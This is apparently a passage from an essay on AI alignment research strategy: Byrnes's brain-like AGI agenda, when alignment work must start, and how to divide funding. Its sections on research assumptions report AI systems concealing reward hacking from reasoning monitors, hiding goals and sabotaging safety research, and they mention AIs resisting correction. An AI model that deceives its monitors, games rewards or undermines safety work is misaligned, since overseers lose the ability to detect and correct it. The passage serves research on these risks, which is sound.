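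Byrnes estimates that the genome specifies compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he wants researchers to find out what those lines are. He says neuroscientists have published thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards, but almost none on what the brain rewards in social life. He gives this project five stars out of five in his list of open problems. He also gives five stars to proving anything at all about the meaning of what an AI has learned, and to teaching an AI to extend a concept sensibly to odd cases, such as whether it is "helpful" to talk a believer out of a false religion. He gives three stars to a secure test environment for a young AGI.

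The programme could fail if the next paradigm isn't much like a brain, or if Byrnes has misunderstood the brain. He lists checking his neuroscience as a separate project, and says people should throw out the rest of the series if the neuroscience is badly wrong. Success might not be enough either, because people with normal social instincts still cheat and start wars, and none of them has had the power of a superintelligence.

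The programme would still be useful if Byrnes is wrong about paradigms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already listed reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, and LLMs now do this too. Byrnes thinks his argument about behaviorist rewards would apply to future LLMs if most of their competence came from reinforcement learning. Engineers also need help designing reward functions. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to the reward functions in leading research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, experts typically write reward functions by adjusting them until the results improve.

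### Why help from AI might come too late

Some researchers hope to leave the hardest alignment problems to AI systems. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a new kind of AI couldn't do this work. An AI that isn't already aligned would have no interest in solving the problem properly. At best it would try to impress people, who have often been impressed by mistaken ideas about alignment.

His second reason is that an AI working on both superintelligence and alignment would finish superintelligence first. By the time the new AI is good enough to help, its makers will need only a little more trial and error to reach superintelligence, while alignment will still need difficult conceptual work on problems nobody has met before. If Greenblatt is right that getting from there to superintelligence takes years, there would be time to use the early systems for alignment research.

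Another hope is that trusted, weaker AIs could supervise stronger ones. *Beyond the Black Box* describes experiments in which strong LLMs trained on weaker models' answers consistently outperformed those models. This is encouraging, but the strong models had already learned a great deal from human text, so the weaker models may only have had to point them to concepts they already had. *Foom & Doom 2* adds an objection about systems that keep learning. If a strong AI has spent six months planning a new company, a weaker AI can't check one of its decisions in isolation. The decision depends on everything the strong AI learned in those months, so the weaker AI would have to repeat most of the project.

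LLMs can still help with alignment research before the new paradigm exists, and Byrnes welcomes that help. They should be most useful for the parts of alignment that researchers can turn into theorems or small experiments, because people can check the results, but nobody has a way to check that a reward function would make a superintelligence kind.

### What each line of research assumes

Research done today can help with a new paradigm only if its assumptions still hold there. Four assumptions cover much of the current work.

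Some alignment research assumes that the AI reasons in text. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a monitor reading a model's written reasoning caught 95% of its cheating on programming tasks, while a monitor that saw only its actions caught 60%. When they trained the model to avoid suspicious thoughts, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Looped Transformers already weaken the assumption that an AI reasons in text, and a learner that didn't think in words would make it false.

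**Researchers can examine the AI's internals.** Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* describes work that uses simple tools to look inside a network for dangers such as hidden goals, without trying to explain the whole network. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The successful teams also searched the training data, so the result shows the value of access more than that of any one tool.

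Researchers could probably inspect the inner workings of a new kind of AI too, because it would still be a program on a chip. Byrnes doubts that inspection would be enough. Some of what the AI knew might be as hard to put into words as a good salesperson's instincts, and there would be millions of pieces of knowledge to examine. The AI would also keep changing as it learned, and a company that paused it for each new inspection would fall behind a less careful rival.

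**The AI has a known reward function.** This assumption would hold for a brain-like AGI, but results from LLMs might still not transfer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage safety research in 12% of tests. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving in other ways. The model had probably learned from human writing that people who cheat often do other bad things, and the instruction broke that association. An AI that hadn't learned from human writing would lack this association, so the warning and the remedy might not apply to it.

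**The AI pursues goals.** This is the least demanding of the four assumptions, and some theoretical work needs little else. One example is agent foundations, which *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* defines as the theory of how intelligent agents should make decisions, including agents with limited computing power and agents that are part of the world they reason about. Taylor and colleagues (2016) said a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the AI never discovering a certain fact or thinking of a certain strategy, which is a useful test for any such work.

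In June 2025 Google DeepMind researchers proved a result of this kind. Any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment, and an observer can recover that model from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes. The observer asks the agent to choose between two goals for the next 100 pushes, either that the door opens more than *k* times or that it opens at most *k* times. As the observer raises *k*, a competent agent switches from the first goal to the second at about 30, which reveals the 30% chance.

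The proof applies to any design, but it assumes a simplified environment that the agent can observe completely. It also reveals the agent's beliefs, whereas alignment mainly requires knowing what the agent wants. Alex Altair, who runs an agent-foundations group called Dovetail, wrote in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* that his work isn't meant to solve most alignment problems. He hopes to make them precise enough for others to solve, postpone or avoid.

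Some claims this general rest on analogy. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that people can never completely align a general agent, and can at best get behaviour that is acceptable to almost everyone almost always, as with well-behaved people and trained animals. But evolution shaped those animals, whereas programmers would choose an AGI's rewards, so the comparison is weak evidence that complete alignment is impossible. The assumption that AGI will pursue goals could also be wrong. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) suggests studying the mechanisms of intelligence whether or not they fit the idea of an agent.

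The next table shows roughly which assumptions would hold for four possible designs.

| Assumption | Looped LLM | Brain-like learner (Byrnes) | World-model planner (LeCun) | System that isn't an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in text | Partly | No | No | Unknown |
| Internals open to study | Yes | Yes, but they keep changing | Yes | Probably |
| Known reward function | Partly, since text also shapes its behaviour | Yes | Yes, as a built-in measure of cost | Probably not |
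| Pursues goals | When developers use it as an agent | Yes | Yes | No |

### When the work has to start

Additional researchers can speed up some alignment work but not all of it. Twenty engineers can build a secure test environment faster than five. But if each step depends on the result of the one before, a larger team may take just as long. Suppose that a problem needs eight years of work in sequence, and that people get two years of notice before a dangerous system arrives:

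8 − 2 = 6

Researchers must start six years before the sign appears. If they wait for the sign, they will finish six years late.

Byrnes's project could have this form. Someone would have to work out how the brain's social instincts work, then write an equivalent in code, then test it in small learners and correct the mistakes. He has worked on the first step for years and still calls his results a sketch that needs experiments. Nobody knows whether all the steps together would take eight years, but they are unlikely to take only two.

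An eight-year project should have started three years ago if superintelligence arrives in five years, the near end of Byrnes's range, but it could wait another 17 years if superintelligence arrives in 25. If every date in the range is equally likely, a project that starts today has an 85% chance of finishing in time, and each year of delay lowers that chance by five percentage points.

AI assistance would help, but it might also shorten the notice. If it doubled the speed of both alignment work and the development of the dangerous system, the project would take four years and the notice would shrink to one year. Researchers would still have to start three years before the sign.

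### How to divide the effort

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano said the value of safety work depends on how likely a disaster is, how much of the future it would destroy and how much extra effort would help. A simple model can turn these considerations into a division of effort. Let *p* be the chance that AGI needs a new paradigm, *c* the fraction of LLM alignment work that would carry over to it, and *x* the share of effort that goes directly to the new paradigm. Suppose that the two routes are equally dangerous and that each doubling of useful effort brings the same benefit. The expected benefit is then

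(1 − *p*) × log(1 − *x*) + *p* × log(*x* + *c*(1 − *x*))

and the best share is

*x* = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*), or zero if *p* is smaller than *c*

| Chance that AGI needs a new paradigm | Best share if nothing carries over | If 20% carries over | If 50% carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 0 |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| 95% | 95% | 94% | 90% |

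Two people who agree that there is an even chance of a new paradigm could therefore recommend anything from none to half of the effort, depending on how much they expect to carry over. If the chance is 95%, the carry-over hardly matters, so Byrnes can largely ignore it.

Worldwide spending on AI safety was about $150 million a year, according to counts up to 2024, and Byrnes estimates that technical alignment work unrelated to LLMs gets well under 1% of that. In the model, a funder who sees a 30% chance of a new paradigm should give such work a 1% share only if about 29% of LLM work would carry over to the new paradigm. That belief is defensible, but few funders have stated it.

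Christiano's point about urgency also lowers the share of research that should go to a new paradigm. Suppose there is an even chance of a new paradigm, nothing carries over, and work on cases within 15 years is worth ten times as much as work on later ones. If LLMs would reach AGI within 15 years and a new paradigm only afterwards, the best share for the new paradigm falls from 50% to 9%. If half of the new-paradigm cases also fall within 15 years, as they would with dates spread evenly over Byrnes's range, the share is 35%. But this discount assumes that later researchers can catch up, and they can't if the work takes eight years of steps that must be done one after another.

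The model assigns every project to one route, but some belong to both. Better reward functions would help with a brain-like AGI and with LLMs that developers train increasingly by trial and error, so a funder could support that work without settling on a value for *p*. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* lists 24 research agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and only six that address why a goal-directed AI would resist correction. The counts are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, but they suggest that work on resistance to correction, which any goal-directed design might show, could use more researchers.

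Money alone may not fill the gap quickly. Raising the share for alignment work unrelated to LLMs to 10% of $150 million would provide $15 million a year, enough for about 60 researchers at $250,000 each. At that rate, the present budget probably pays for six at most, so the first few years of any expansion would largely be spent training people.
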